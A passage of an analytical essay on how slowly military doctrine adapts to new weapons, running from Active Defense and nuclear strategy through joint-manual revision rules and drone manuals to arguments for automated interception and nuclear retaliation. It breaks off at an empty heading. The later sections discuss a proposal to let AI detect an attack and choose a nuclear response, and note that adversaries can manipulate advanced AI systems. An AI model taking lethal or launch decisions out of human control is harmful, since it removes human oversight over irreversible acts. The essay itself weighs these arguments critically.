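TRADOC distributed about 176,000 copies of the manual, and officers read them. On 10 September 1976, ten weeks after publication, NATO's supreme commander, Alexander Haig, wrote to DePuy that the manual might encourage defence for its own sake. Others objected that it focused on numbers of weapons and neglected morale, or that it suited only a war in Europe. Starry, by then commanding a corps in Germany, found that he had no way to counter the Soviet forces that would arrive behind the first wave. DePuy had said that the manual would be "genuine doctrine" only once 51 per cent of commanders followed it by instinct, which he expected to take several years, but it never reached that point.

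In 1982 the Army replaced the doctrine in its 1976 manual with AirLand Battle, which emphasised attacking the enemy throughout the depth of the battlefield (TRADOC, *AirLand battle emerges*). Historians disagree about what caused the change. Herbert thinks the Army rejected a manual that a few generals had written in haste and imposed on everyone else. Kaufman replies in *Continuity and Evolution* (2012) that nobody has shown that the controversy influenced the people with the authority to change doctrine. Kaufman sees Starry as the decisive figure, who had helped write the 1976 manual, met its limits as a corps commander, and then took over TRADOC in 1977.

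If Herbert is right, an army can rely on open criticism to correct a bad manual, but if Kaufman is right, it also needs one of the critics to be in charge. It is hard to tell from the evidence which of them is right, because Haig's letter and Starry's own doubts both came within about a year of the manual's publication.

Huba Wass de Czege, who helped write the Army's 1982 manual, did not think it was good enough. In AUSA's *Lessons from the Past*, he reckons that the Army needed 13 years and three manuals, the last in 1986, to produce a "right enough" doctrine. The Army used that doctrine against Iraq in 1991 and, in its own study of the war, judged that it had held up well. However, the Army had written it for fighting Soviet forces in Germany and never used it against them.

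### Nuclear strategy, 1945 to 1961

DePuy kept any real doctrine for nuclear battle out of the 1976 manual, partly for secrecy and partly because the West Germans would have objected. Although nuclear weapons were 31 years old by then, he also considered nuclear war so theoretical that the Army should not build a doctrine on a guess.

American leaders had already adopted one nuclear strategy and abandoned it. These decisions were policy more than doctrine, because presidents and their advisers made them, but the armed forces had to build their doctrine on them. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and the Americans tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The National Security Council approved a general strategy, NSC 162/2, on 29 October 1953, more than eight years after Hiroshima. Under it, the United States would treat nuclear weapons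 in a war "as available for use as other munitions".

People soon called the strategy *massive retaliation*. The idea was that the possibility of a nuclear reply would deter any Communist attack, so the country would need fewer soldiers. This appealed to Eisenhower, who thought that overspending on defence would damage the economy on which security depended, and to a public that wanted no more wars like the one in Korea.

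According to Bacevich, the people who drafted NSC 162/2 could already see that an American threat to use nuclear weapons over a minor attack would become hard to believe once the Soviet Union had enough of them to hit the United States. The Army pressed this objection for the rest of the decade. It had an interest in doing so, since massive retaliation left it with little to do, but the objection was sound. Taylor argued in *The Uncertain Trumpet* for a "flexible response", meaning forces that could answer an attack without going straight to nuclear war. Kennedy took up the idea in 1961, a little over seven years after NSC 162/2, and NATO followed in 1967.

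Meanwhile the weapons kept changing. The Army had expected to be the only side with small nuclear weapons, but by the late 1950s the Soviets had them too. In October 1959 Colonel Francis Bradley argued in the magazine *Army* that the United States could not beat the Soviets without nuclear weapons and should prepare to use them. Collins, also a colonel then, answered in the next issue that nothing worthwhile could come of using them. Colonel DePuy, 17 years before his own manual, replied to both that the only rational purpose of nuclear weapons on the battlefield was to stop the enemy from using theirs. In 1961, just as the Army was giving up its plans for atomic battle, it fielded the Davy Crockett, a launcher that gave battalions a nuclear warhead with a range of a mile and a quarter.

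Nobody could test any of these strategies. The war did not come, which is what one would expect if massive retaliation worked, if flexible response worked, or if Soviet leaders never intended to attack.

### Fast doctrine and good doctrine

| Doctrine | Counted from | Adopted | Time taken | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French provisional instruction | Armistice, November 1918 | October 1921 | 2 years 11 months | Revised after 15 years |
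| Pentomic division | Eisenhower's policy, October 1953 | Autumn 1956 | 3 years | Dropped after about 4 years |
| Active Defense | Arab-Israeli war, October 1973 | July 1976 | 2 years 9 months | Replaced after about 6 years |
| AirLand Battle | Active Defense, July 1976 | 1982 | About 6 years | Revised in 1986, used in 1991 |
| Massive retaliation | Hiroshima, August 1945 | October 1953 | 8 years 2 months | Dropped after about 7 years |

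The starting dates are debatable. Counting from Hiroshima, for example, the Pentomic division took 11 years to develop. But speed is not a good predictor of quality under any reasonable choice of dates. The doctrine that took longest to develop of the five lasted hardly longer than Active Defense, and the doctrine with the best reputation took twice as long to develop as the manual it replaced.

Honest testing seems to have mattered more. Desert Rock VI was staged for show, and junior officers who doubted the Pentomic division had good reason to keep quiet. Supporters of Active Defense ran its war game, but afterwards thousands of officers could read the manual and criticize it in print, and the Army had years of those objections to draw on when it wrote AirLand Battle. Testing was also weak outside the Army. Katsos (2021) notes in *U.S. Joint Doctrine Development and Influence on NATO* that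 the American services used to publish their joint doctrine without formally evaluating it.

Military institutions can benefit from changing doctrine slowly. During the First World War, Pétain refused to copy Germany's elite assault regiments, and in 1918 the German offensives faltered after those regiments had worn themselves out against French defences in depth. The U.S. Army never accepted massive retaliation, so it still had officers who believed in conventional forces when Kennedy wanted them. DePuy's refusal to write a nuclear doctrine in 1976 may have spared the Army another reorganization like the Pentomic division. Because commanders absorb a new manual slowly, the Army could replace Active Defense before most of them acted on it by instinct.

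However, slow change keeps bad ideas in place as well as good ones. Weygand's revision would probably have improved French doctrine, but it failed in the same cautious army that had been right about assault regiments. Herbert also credits the hasty 1976 manual with reviving serious debate about doctrine, which suggests that an army can gain by publishing early and letting its officers find the mistakes. That works if there is time to correct them. If war had come in 1977, the Army would have fought by a manual that one of its authors was already finding inadequate.

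Evidence that doctrine lags behind a weapon does not show that an army should rush to write new doctrine. An army that rushed out rules for supervising automatic guns could end up writing them for equipment that does not yet work as promised, as the Pentomic reformers did with their doctrine.

### What famous cases leave out

Historians usually study doctrines that became famous for what followed them. France lost in 1940, and AirLand Battle preceded a victory. Few people write about a manual that an army revised on time and used without incident, or about one that stayed out of date for 20 years and did no harm. The famous cases can therefore show that a hurried doctrine may fail, but not how often hurried doctrines fail or whether they fail more often than slow ones.

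Kuo points out that nearly all theories of military innovation rest on changes that improved performance, and that Rosen looked for harmful innovations in the American armed forces and reported no clear-cut case. The Pentomic division looks like a strong candidate for a harmful innovation. A researcher who counts only successful changes as innovations will conclude that armies should innovate more.

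Hindsight also affects how historians judge each case. If the main German attack in 1940 had come through central Belgium, where Gamelin had sent many of his best troops, historians might now consider the methodical battle a sensible doctrine for an army of reservists. In each case, too, the weapons, the budget and the generals in charge all changed within a few years of one another, so historians cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. A record of every manual an army has issued, including the unremarkable ones, would not solve that problem, but it would show how long revision normally takes.

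## How long doctrine takes to change now

Armed forces publish the rules for writing their manuals, so it is easier to find out how long a revision should take than how long it actually takes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replaced the rules for American joint doctrine on 13 November 2025. A full revision now nominally takes 300 days, and two shorter procedures cover smaller or more urgent changes.

### Three ways to change a joint manual

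A full revision can change anything in a manual, including its scope. It begins with a directive that sets the outline and deadlines, and the services and commands have 28 days to comment on it. A writing team then has 90 days to produce a draft. Coordination takes about another 120 days. Reviewers spend 60 of those days reading the draft and sending comments, then meet as a working group, settle most disputes by discussion and vote on the rest. The directive and the preparation of a text for signature together take about 90 days.

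Some of this delay has a purpose. A reviewer can object, for example, that a passage might contribute to friendly fire, and the working group has to address the objection if a general or admiral backs it. Without this review, an army would publish sooner but might discover such passages only when troops used them.

The 300-day count begins after the manual's sponsors assess the existing edition, and the rules set no time limit for that assessment. The count ends before lawyers review the text and a senior officer signs it. Writers who miss a deadline can ask for an extension, and the Joint Staff can order a second round of coordination.

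A 100-day change makes limited updates, such as correcting misleading text or updating a technique. Authors have 30 days to write it, and reviewers have 30 days to comment on the affected passages only. An urgent change addresses a danger to personnel, a limitation that makes operations less effective, or a sudden shift in priorities. A general, an admiral or a civilian of equal rank has to request it. The staff have seven working days to accept the request, and the authors normally have 14 days to write the text. Reviewers then have three working days to comment, and a working group meets within ten more working days. If every step took the full time, an urgent change would take about six weeks to reach signature.

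A joint doctrine note, which serves as a stopgap, also has a 100-day schedule. But members normally vote on whether to write one at a conference that typically meets twice a year, so a proposal could wait months before the 100 days begin.

On paper, these rules are much faster than those the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2020) issued, which an intermediate version replaced in June 2023. Under the 2020 rules, a new joint publication took 20 months to develop and another two and a half to approve, and two successive drafts each went out for about 60 days of comment. A new publication now follows the 300-day schedule, normally with one round of comment, so a text should be ready for signature in about ten months instead of about 21. The 2020 rules already gave reviewers only three working days to comment on an urgent change, and they included a fast track that could produce a new publication in about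 a year.

The time saved is harder to calculate for existing manuals. In 2020 the assessment before a major revision could take 210 days by itself: 90 to collect questionnaire answers, 90 to analyse them and 30 to approve the result. Since the 300-day clock starts only after the assessment, part of the apparent saving may come from not counting that time.

The Joint Staff has also promised faster revisions before. In *Adaptive Doctrine*, two of its officers, Browder and Lewis (2017), announced that circulating one draft instead of two would cut a revision from 17 months to 12. The new target of ten months could mean steady progress, or that the old target was not met. It is too early to check the new target against results, because a revision begun on the day the rules took effect would have been ready for signature only on 9 September 2026.

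How often revisions start matters at least as much as how long they take. Under the 2020 rules, the Joint Staff would remove a manual that had gone five years without revision. A manual replaced every five years is almost five years old just before its replacement appears, even if the replacement was written quickly.

### The Army's drone manuals

The U.S. Army also publishes its own manuals. It updated Field Manual 3-0, its capstone manual on operations, in March 2025, three years and a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to the Army, the new edition instructs units to "protect against constant observation" and advises them to make first contact with the enemy through sensors, uncrewed systems or the smallest possible group of soldiers. It also has new examples from the war in Ukraine. A year later, the Army was still finishing a techniques manual on using small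 drones.

The general manual therefore changed before the specific one, although the Army intends its techniques to change fastest. This is understandable, since it is easier to tell everyone to assume that a drone is watching than to explain how a platoon should fly drones when the models keep changing. The Army has updated its counter-drone manual faster, with the last two editions published 21 months apart.

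The Army also hopes that AI will help it write doctrine faster. Sampson, a reporter and former Army officer, notes that developing doctrine has historically taken years. Stenson (2026) reports in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* that the Army's doctrine directorate at Fort Leavenworth is training all its writers to use AI tools, with one expert in each division. The directorate is also working with industry on a tool for doctrine writers across the Army. One existing tool searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a job that could once take days. As of February 2026, the gains in drafting were small. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan recalled giving a tool some initial thoughts and getting back three paragraphs, of which the writers used one sentence.

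The tools can also invent facts and confuse their sources. In one case, an AI-generated question for a doctrine test relied on an outdated manual, and the mistake was noticed only because the person setting the test was an expert on the topic. The tools are meant to reduce lag, but an army has many more old manuals than current ones, and a less expert reviewer could have put old doctrine back into circulation. Richard Creed, the directorate's head, says that people will check every line an AI model produces.

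Faster drafting would not save much time unless review also became faster. On the joint schedule, a machine that wrote a perfect draft in an afternoon would shorten the process from 300 days to 210.

### Six weeks in Ukraine

Technology in the Ukraine war changes much faster than doctrine does on any of these schedules. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* quotes Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, as saying that current technology has a "six week learning cycle on the battlefield". CSIS finds this most acute in electronic warfare, where one side learns to jam drones and the other learns to get around the jamming. Reynolds's figure is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement, and it concerns technology, not doctrine.

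If the figure is right, about seven learning cycles pass during a 300-day revision and about two during a 100-day change. An urgent change that used all the time allowed would take about one cycle.

Other estimates vary widely because they describe different things. Mick Ryan estimates that unit tactics change every one to two weeks, which is three to six times as fast as Reynolds's estimate. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) puts the "adaptation cycles" for the weapons of the West's adversaries at six to 18 months.

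| What changes | Time for one cycle | Cycles in 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tactics in Ukraine (Ryan) | 1 to 2 weeks | 21 to 43 |
| Battlefield technology in Ukraine (Reynolds) | 6 weeks | About 7 |
| Adversaries' weapons (Ruzic) | 6 to 18 months | 0.5 to 1.6 |

A 300-day revision is hopelessly slow for the tactics and roughly fast enough for the weapons.

Even seven cycles of new technology may leave a joint manual largely correct. Suppose a manual's section on drones tells troops to jam the control link and to assume that the enemy can always see them. In Ukraine, the first instruction lost much of its value when operators began flying drones on fibre-optic cable, and more when some drones could lock on to a target by themselves in the last part of the flight. Neither invention affected the second instruction. Joint manuals consist mainly of principles like the second, and include techniques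 only to clarify the discussion or fill gaps in the services' own manuals.

Small changes can still add up to a large one. CSIS reports that drones have made armoured columns so vulnerable that troops on both sides now advance in smaller groups, often on foot, and that Russian forces have used donkeys and horses to carry supplies. A manual that still called for massing armour would be wrong about a basic principle, and the number of cycles would not show when it had become wrong.

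If a technique really lasts only six weeks, even an urgent change to doctrine would arrive at about the time the technique stopped working. Soldiers have to pass such lessons directly from unit to unit, or get them from quick guides that lack the authority of doctrine.

An army with automatic anti-drone guns would need both lasting principles and instructions that can change quickly. Rules on who may switch a gun to automatic fire, and what that person must first find out about friendly aircraft, could stand for years. The score at which the software labels an object hostile, like a jamming technique, may need to change whenever the enemy's drones do.

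### The pace of AI

Even a shorter revision process may fall behind AI if AI progress also speeds up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an assessment of the acceleration of AI research and development at the company Anthropic in October 2026.

The 2020 rules allowed about 600 days, or just under 20 months, for developing a new joint publication. The Joint Staff has roughly halved its schedule since then. But if AI models came to improve twice as fast as before, they would advance about as far during the shorter process as they once did during the longer one.

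Advances at AI companies take time to reach weapons. Ruzic writes that defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. Joint doctrine describes existing capabilities, so a new model matters to it mainly once troops have it. The 2025 rules provide for "futures chapters", in which authors can discuss possible future challenges, but these will partly be guesswork.

Software in weapons already in use can change much sooner. Ruzic reports that German contractors send updates directly to Ukraine in response to combat experience. A drone or automatic gun could therefore behave differently from one month to the next while its appearance and manual stayed the same.

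### Proposals for adapting faster

People who want American forces to adapt faster mostly blame something other than the doctrine manuals for the delay. In SCSP's *Adaptation War*, Ryan argues that the main obstacle is a culture with too little tolerance for failure. Ryan wants the armed forces to consider officers' attitude to risk when choosing leaders, and service chiefs to define which failures are acceptable. The report also recommends AI tools that combine lessons from scattered sources, and an Indo-Pacific lessons centre similar to NATO's. Ryan thinks this is urgent because China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share what they learn. If they do, a country at peace may face an opponent that has learned from a partner's war.

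Clark, Crone and Patt, in *The Quick and the Dead*, emphasize infrastructure more. They propose a loop called "Adaptation in Contact", in which combat and intelligence produce data, engineers use the data to change software, equipment and tactics, and tested changes reach the force before the enemy can react. They see three barriers in the United States: the people who fight are separated from the people who equip them, operations are separated from intelligence, and budgets depend on predictions of what forces will need. They would run separate loops for different missions, each at its own speed. Separate loops fit the evidence better than a single schedule, since a jamming technique goes out of date much sooner than a joint principle.

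Clark and colleagues argue that the advantage comes from changing the force between engagements rather than from making faster decisions during one. An army could therefore update its drones every six weeks and still have an officer approve every shot. But Clark and colleagues also want channels that can deliver updates to the front within hours, which would give crews very little time to learn how a changed system behaves.

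Ruzic blames the way Western countries buy weapons. Sanctions made Russia settle for cheap weapons that it could improve quickly, such as the Lancet, a drone that dives onto its target and costs $30,000 to $35,000. Two of the five reforms Ruzic proposes are to work with allies to test weapons in combat, under ethics boards that decide within 72 hours, and to judge a weapon by its cost per result.

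Ruzic contrasts Western programmes of five to ten years with adversary cycles of six to 18 months. The comparison is uneven because the first figure is the time to take a new system from concept to deployment, while the second is the time to adapt. Some of the evidence on the Lancet drone is also weak, since the 77.7 per cent hit rate is Russia's own claim. Ruzic accepts that other countries could copy parts of Ukraine's wartime system, but not all of it in peacetime, because it depends on a threat to the nation's existence.

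### Doctrine general enough to last

Another approach is to write doctrine that new equipment cannot easily make obsolete. Nora Bensahel told Army Times that armed forces have to train to fight in a particular way, but will probably choose the wrong one. Bensahel thinks they should therefore prepare to change, and that this depends on doctrine, technology and leadership together. The American military's doctrine of *mission command* is meant to help. Under it, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates as free as possible to decide how to achieve it. AirLand Battle is a partial precedent for doctrine that outlasts its original purpose, since the Army wrote it for a war in Germany and used it in Iraq.

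Ben Connable, a retired Marine intelligence officer, told Army Times that the armed forces already collect plenty of lessons but fail to turn them into knowledge, and that digitisation is making this worse. If he is right, the tools that both Ryan and Clark et al. want could deliver lessons faster than the forces can learn them.

General doctrine also leaves many practical questions open. "Protect against constant observation" is sound advice, but a sergeant cannot use it to decide whether to leave an automatic gun switched on overnight. Under mission command, the commander trusts the sergeant to understand what the commander wants, but an automatic gun can only apply the criteria someone has given it. An army that automates more of its defences will therefore need more specific instructions, which go out of date soonest.

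### What publication dates leave out

Soldiers often start using equipment before a manual covers it. On 20 July 2025, two snipers from the Washington National Guard launched a drone during an exercise at Yakima, where their section was preparing for a new reconnaissance role. Eight months later, the Army still had not finished its manual on using small drones, which is consistent with Creed's view that experience has to come first.

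A new manual does not show that units have changed, since soldiers can receive it and carry on as before. Bensahel says that junior leaders in Iraq and Afghanistan often adapted while senior leaders and institutions were slower. Publication dates would show only the slower, institutional change. To measure how far practice lags behind technology, researchers would have to observe what units do in exercises and combat and compare it with their manuals at the time.

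## The arguments for letting machines respond

The case for automated response rests on several premises: that some attacks leave people no time to decide, that people fail to act on warnings, that an attack may kill or cut off the leaders who would have to reply, that an enemy fears a reply more if nobody can stop it, and that a rival who automates will be faster. Some of these support automated interception but provide little reason for automated retaliation. Outdated manuals are not in themselves a reason to hand a decision to a machine, since an army can adapt before its manuals are updated.

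### Attacks that leave no time

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile skimming the sea until it comes over the horizon. If the radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at five metres, the missile comes into view about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it arrives 92 seconds later. Suppose the ship needs 10 seconds to establish a track, 10 to rule out a friendly aircraft and 20 for an interceptor to reach the missile, and the interception must happen at least 10 seconds before impact. That leaves the captain 42 seconds to decide whether to fire. Two subsonic sea-skimming missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark in 1987, and the ship never fired at them.

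A missile three times as fast would arrive in 31 seconds, but the steps other than the decision would take 40, so automating only the decision would not save the ship. Defenders would also have to detect the missile earlier or speed up the other steps.

Short-range ballistic missiles leave more time. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) puts the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud at three to four minutes. Patriot, the American system for shooting such missiles down, needs about 20 seconds to detect the launch and another 20 to choose a launcher and load data into the interceptor. Between these steps, an officer takes 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, the predicted impact point and the target's identity. If the interceptor flies for 30 seconds, between 50 and 160 seconds remain. That is enough for one missile, but if several arrived together, the same officer would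 have to verify them all. Patriot can therefore run in a semi-automatic mode, which waits for the crew's consent, or an automatic mode, which fires without it.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a timeline for the American response to a Russian launch of intercontinental missiles. A satellite detects the missiles within a minute, and warning teams report how confident they are by the fourth. The president has heard the options by the tenth minute and then has seven minutes to deliberate. The order takes about five minutes to reach the missile crews and be carried out, and the American missiles take another five to leave their silos. Russian warheads start landing at minute 27. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) says the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, and NTI, a group that works on nuclear risks, says two or three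 at best.

A missile from a submarine near the coast takes about 15 minutes to reach its target. If the other steps took as long as they do in Blair's timeline, the president would have to give the order as soon as the briefing ended, and only the first American missiles would launch in time. A 1968 history of the Strategic Air Command, which the National Security Archive (2019) has published in part, suggested that firing on warning was the best military solution to this problem.

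| Threat | Time before impact | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 metres a second | 92 seconds from the horizon | 42 seconds |
| Sea-skimming missile, 900 metres a second | 31 seconds from the horizon | None |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 3 to 4 minutes | 50 to 160 seconds |
| Submarine-launched missile | About 15 minutes | None |
| Intercontinental missile | 27 to 30 minutes | About 7 minutes |

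The United States does not have to launch its silo-based missiles before Russian missiles destroy them, although the last two rows assume that it must. In Blair's own timeline, American submarines start to fire at minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers follow 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) find that the pressure to fire within minutes applies mainly to missiles in silos, because they cannot move. They add that the United States has a long-standing policy not to rely on launching these missiles on warning.

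Lack of time is therefore a strong argument for automated interception, which is useless if late, but a weak one for automated retaliation.

The likely harm from each kind of error also favours letting machines respond. Bertuccelli estimates that a missed missile could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If the death tolls are 1,000 and 10, and the interceptor always works, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 1 per cent. If the interceptor stopped only one missile in ten, the threshold would rise to about 9 per cent. Most missiles also kill far fewer than 1,000 people, which raises the threshold further. No similar calculation favours a hasty counterstrike, because it does not stop the missiles already in flight.

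### Warnings that people ignore

At 7.02 a.m. on 7 December 1941, two privates at the Opana radar station on Oahu, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, picked up a large group of aircraft 137 miles to the north. Elliott called the Army's information centre at Fort Shafter four minutes later. The only officer there, a fighter pilot named Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, told the station not to worry about it. According to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*, the Japanese attack began at 7.50, so the radar had given the defenders 48 minutes' warning.

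Pearl Harbor looks like a perfect case for automation. Radar did detect the incoming aircraft, but partly by luck, because the radars had orders to operate only from 4 to 7 a.m. and all but one had just shut down. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of Colonel Kenneth P. Bergquist*, Bergquist, who was trying to organise the warning centre, also recalled unreliable generators and a gap in coverage to the east.

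The centre had no working procedure for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. It needed liaison officers from the Navy, the bomber force and other organisations, who would know where their own aircraft were. Bergquist had asked for them at a meeting on 24 November but got none before the attack. He had put pilots like Tyler on the roster mainly to learn, and could not remember telling them to call him if anything happened. Tyler told the Roberts Commission, "I did not know what my duties were" (*Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*). He had seen the plotting board in use only once before, and he suspected that the aircraft were American B-17 bombers arriving from the mainland.

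Commanders had left the centre in this state. The Signal Corps and the air defenders had argued over who should set up the radars, and Bergquist thought the headquarters' decision in favour of the Signal Corps had caused a delay of about a month. General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, had the radars run for training, without "any idea it would be real", as HistoryNet quotes him. The Army's aircraft were on four hours' notice, according to the findings reprinted in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. The National WWII Museum's *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference* adds that the anti-aircraft guns meant to protect the harbour were not in position or had their ammunition locked up. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) extends the blame to Washington. The commanders in Hawaii were counting on Washington for timely warning,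 and Washington assumed, without checking, that they had become more vigilant.

The failure therefore lay mostly in doctrine and command. An automatic alarm would still have helped, because 48 minutes was enough time to wake gun crews and unlock ammunition, though not to launch fighters that were on four hours' notice. Automatic guns would have been dangerous, because the B-17s were due that morning and a gun that fired at every unidentified aircraft could have shot them down.

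Machines might have been more useful for connecting separate reports. The destroyer Ward had helped sink a small submarine off the harbour before 6.45, and its report reached the naval base's watch officer at 7.12, six minutes after Elliott's call. Nobody connected the two in time. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) opposes automated nuclear launch but favours automating this kind of analysis. He describes how American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship Aleksandrovsk at a nuclear storage base in 1962 and later in Cuba, but did not connect the evidence until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had ended.

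Human failure to act on warnings supports automating sensing and alarms, and also interception where the machine can identify its target. It gives little support to automated retaliation, because people could tell without a machine that Japan had attacked once bombs were falling on Pearl Harbor.

### Leaders killed or cut off

An officer can order a missile shot down without the president, but only the president can order an American nuclear strike. The risk of losing contact with the president therefore affects retaliation more than missile defense. An enemy might hope to escape retaliation by killing the president and the successors or cutting their communications. Chambers and colleagues consider a cruise missile or hypersonic glide vehicle aimed at national leaders the most worrying threat to decision time. A president who expected to lose contact with the forces might also order a strike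 too early. Researchers have used a wargame to study how this vulnerability affects decisions.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for ordering a launch if its leaders could not. President Eisenhower had addressed the same problem through pre-delegation. In May 1957 he authorised the preparation of instructions under which a few senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without asking him. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) names the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic among them. The permission applied to major attacks when there was no time or no way to reach higher authority, and it lapsed once communication was possible again.

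The surviving text for the bomber and missile force is stricter than that summary suggests. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, one provision applied only if a nuclear attack had actually occurred, officers had authenticated it through approved procedures, and the Joint Chiefs were unreachable. A parallel order in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required commanders to warn crewed retaliatory forces, which can be recalled while missiles cannot, that they might be called back before reaching their targets.

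Pre-delegation was dangerous because the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. The commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war in response to a Soviet tank offensive. Eisenhower saw the danger of delegating too far, and said in 1958 that giving the authority to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out". The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept the instructions, and that unnamed sources in 1998 said parts of the system still existed.

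The possibility of losing its leaders shows that a state needs someone or something else to take the decision, but not that this must be a machine. A surviving commander can ask questions that the designers of a machine did not think of, such as why an attack has stopped after one explosion. The argument for a machine is stronger if all the commanders might die too, but submarine crews would probably still be alive even then.

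### A reply that nobody can stop

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can strengthen a threat by giving up the power to back down. After a nuclear attack has destroyed their country, leaders would gain very little by killing millions of people in the attacking country, so an attacker might hope that they would not retaliate. The attacker would have no such hope if a machine would retaliate regardless.

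The commitment works only if the enemy knows about it and believes nobody will switch it off. Eisenhower's instructions could not have deterred anyone in this way, because he wanted only six or seven commanders to read them and their existence stayed secret until the early 1980s.

Making retaliation certain may also add little deterrence. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 from an unanswered attack and lose 100 if there were a reply. The attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of a reply exceeds about 1 per cent, so raising that chance from 90 to 100 per cent would hardly affect a rational attacker's decision. A guaranteed reply would matter more if the attacker thought that killing the leaders would otherwise bring the chance close to zero. Schelling himself stressed that a threat can deter even when it leaves something to chance.

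A machine that retaliates automatically will also retaliate after a false alarm. If the yearly chance of a deliberate attack were 1 in 1,000 and the machine halved it, but also had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, the total risk would rise by half. Nobody knows the real figures, but supporters of automatic retaliation have to show that it would prevent more wars than it started. If deliberate attack is very unlikely, a low error rate is not enough to show this.

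Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, made the best-known case for an American automated response system. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were shrinking warning time, perhaps to six minutes for a hypersonic cruise missile. They considered building forces able to absorb a first strike, adopting a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent, and placing American missiles close enough to rivals to give them equally little time. Each option had serious drawbacks, and the first meant accepting the deaths of many Americans. As a fourth option, they proposed that the president choose responses in advance and that artificial intelligence detect an attack, select the appropriate response and direct the forces.

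They acknowledged that this would go further than Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack. They also conceded that artificial intelligence was "no panacea", and said that which option the country chose was not their main concern. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up their solution as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button.

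O'Brien replied that warning time had hardly changed. On a long flight, a glide vehicle such as Russia's Avangard is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more time but be less sure where it would land. Russia's nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, could threaten a port but not a headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could threaten Washington, but they could during the Cold War too. O'Brien is convincing on the first two weapons but less so on cruise missiles, because an old weakness can still be serious, and Chambers and colleagues were worried about this one in the same year.

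O'Brien also objects to the machine itself, regardless of how much time there is. Before a nuclear war, an enemy would probably feed American sensors false data and attack the satellites and networks that carry real data. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that plays Go better than any person, but both players of Go can see every piece. They also note that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as it can learn a game. O'Brien adds that a system cautious enough to ignore missing or strange data may also fail to launch in the cases the country built it for.

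### A faster rival

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race to build advanced AI would speed up military automation and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. They note that several nations have given assurances that they will not let AI decide on nuclear launches, but doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them. Automated decisions might especially appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and if one side automates, the other has a reason to follow.

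A rival's speed is a stronger reason to automate in some situations than in others. If a rival takes one second instead of ten minutes to decide on a launch, the missile flies no faster. The defender's time to respond starts when a sensor detects the missile, so it stays the same unless the rival's speed also reduces earlier warning, such as from visible preparations. Speed matters much more when two sides fight continuously and react to each other, as when one side's drones face the other's jammers. It matters most in cyber defence, where the attack itself can run at the speed of a computer.

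A side that retaliates more slowly loses little if its weapons can survive an attack. Automating retaliation would also give the rival a system to deceive. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that clever adversaries can manipulate today's most advanced AI systems. Lowther and McGiffin's option of deliberately shortening an enemy's warning time could intensify the race, since the enemy could respond with an automatic launcher of its own.

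### Rules that engineers write

A government might end up with automatic rules even if none of these arguments persuaded it to automate, because it had no other rules. Tyler had no procedure for an unidentified group of aircraft, so he had to guess. Software, by contrast, must assign some action to every input, even if only "do nothing", so an engineer has to write any rule that doctrine does not supply.

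Patriot's screen marks friendly aircraft in green, hostile ones in red and unknown ones in amber. Someone must decide what counts as hostile, and what happens to an amber track heading for a city while the system is in automatic mode. Armies normally answer such questions in doctrine and rules of engagement. In Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the machine would decide which plan best met "the criteria designed by programmers". Such criteria function as doctrine but are not official doctrine, because nobody has had to approve them as such or teach them.

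Slow doctrine makes automation tempting because a joint manual has to go through months of review, whereas a contractor can set a threshold in an afternoon and deliver a working system. The commander who receives the system may never learn that someone had to choose the threshold.

Eisenhower's instructions were preset rules too, but he reviewed drafts and tightened the wording himself over several years. In 1959 he asked the deputy defence secretary to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" on the "letter and spirit" of the text. Software can follow only the letter, but testers can run a software rule against thousands of simulated attacks, which nobody could do with Tyler. Armies could get that benefit and keep control of the rule by sending it through the same review as a manual, though this would bring some of the same delay.

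### Ways to buy time

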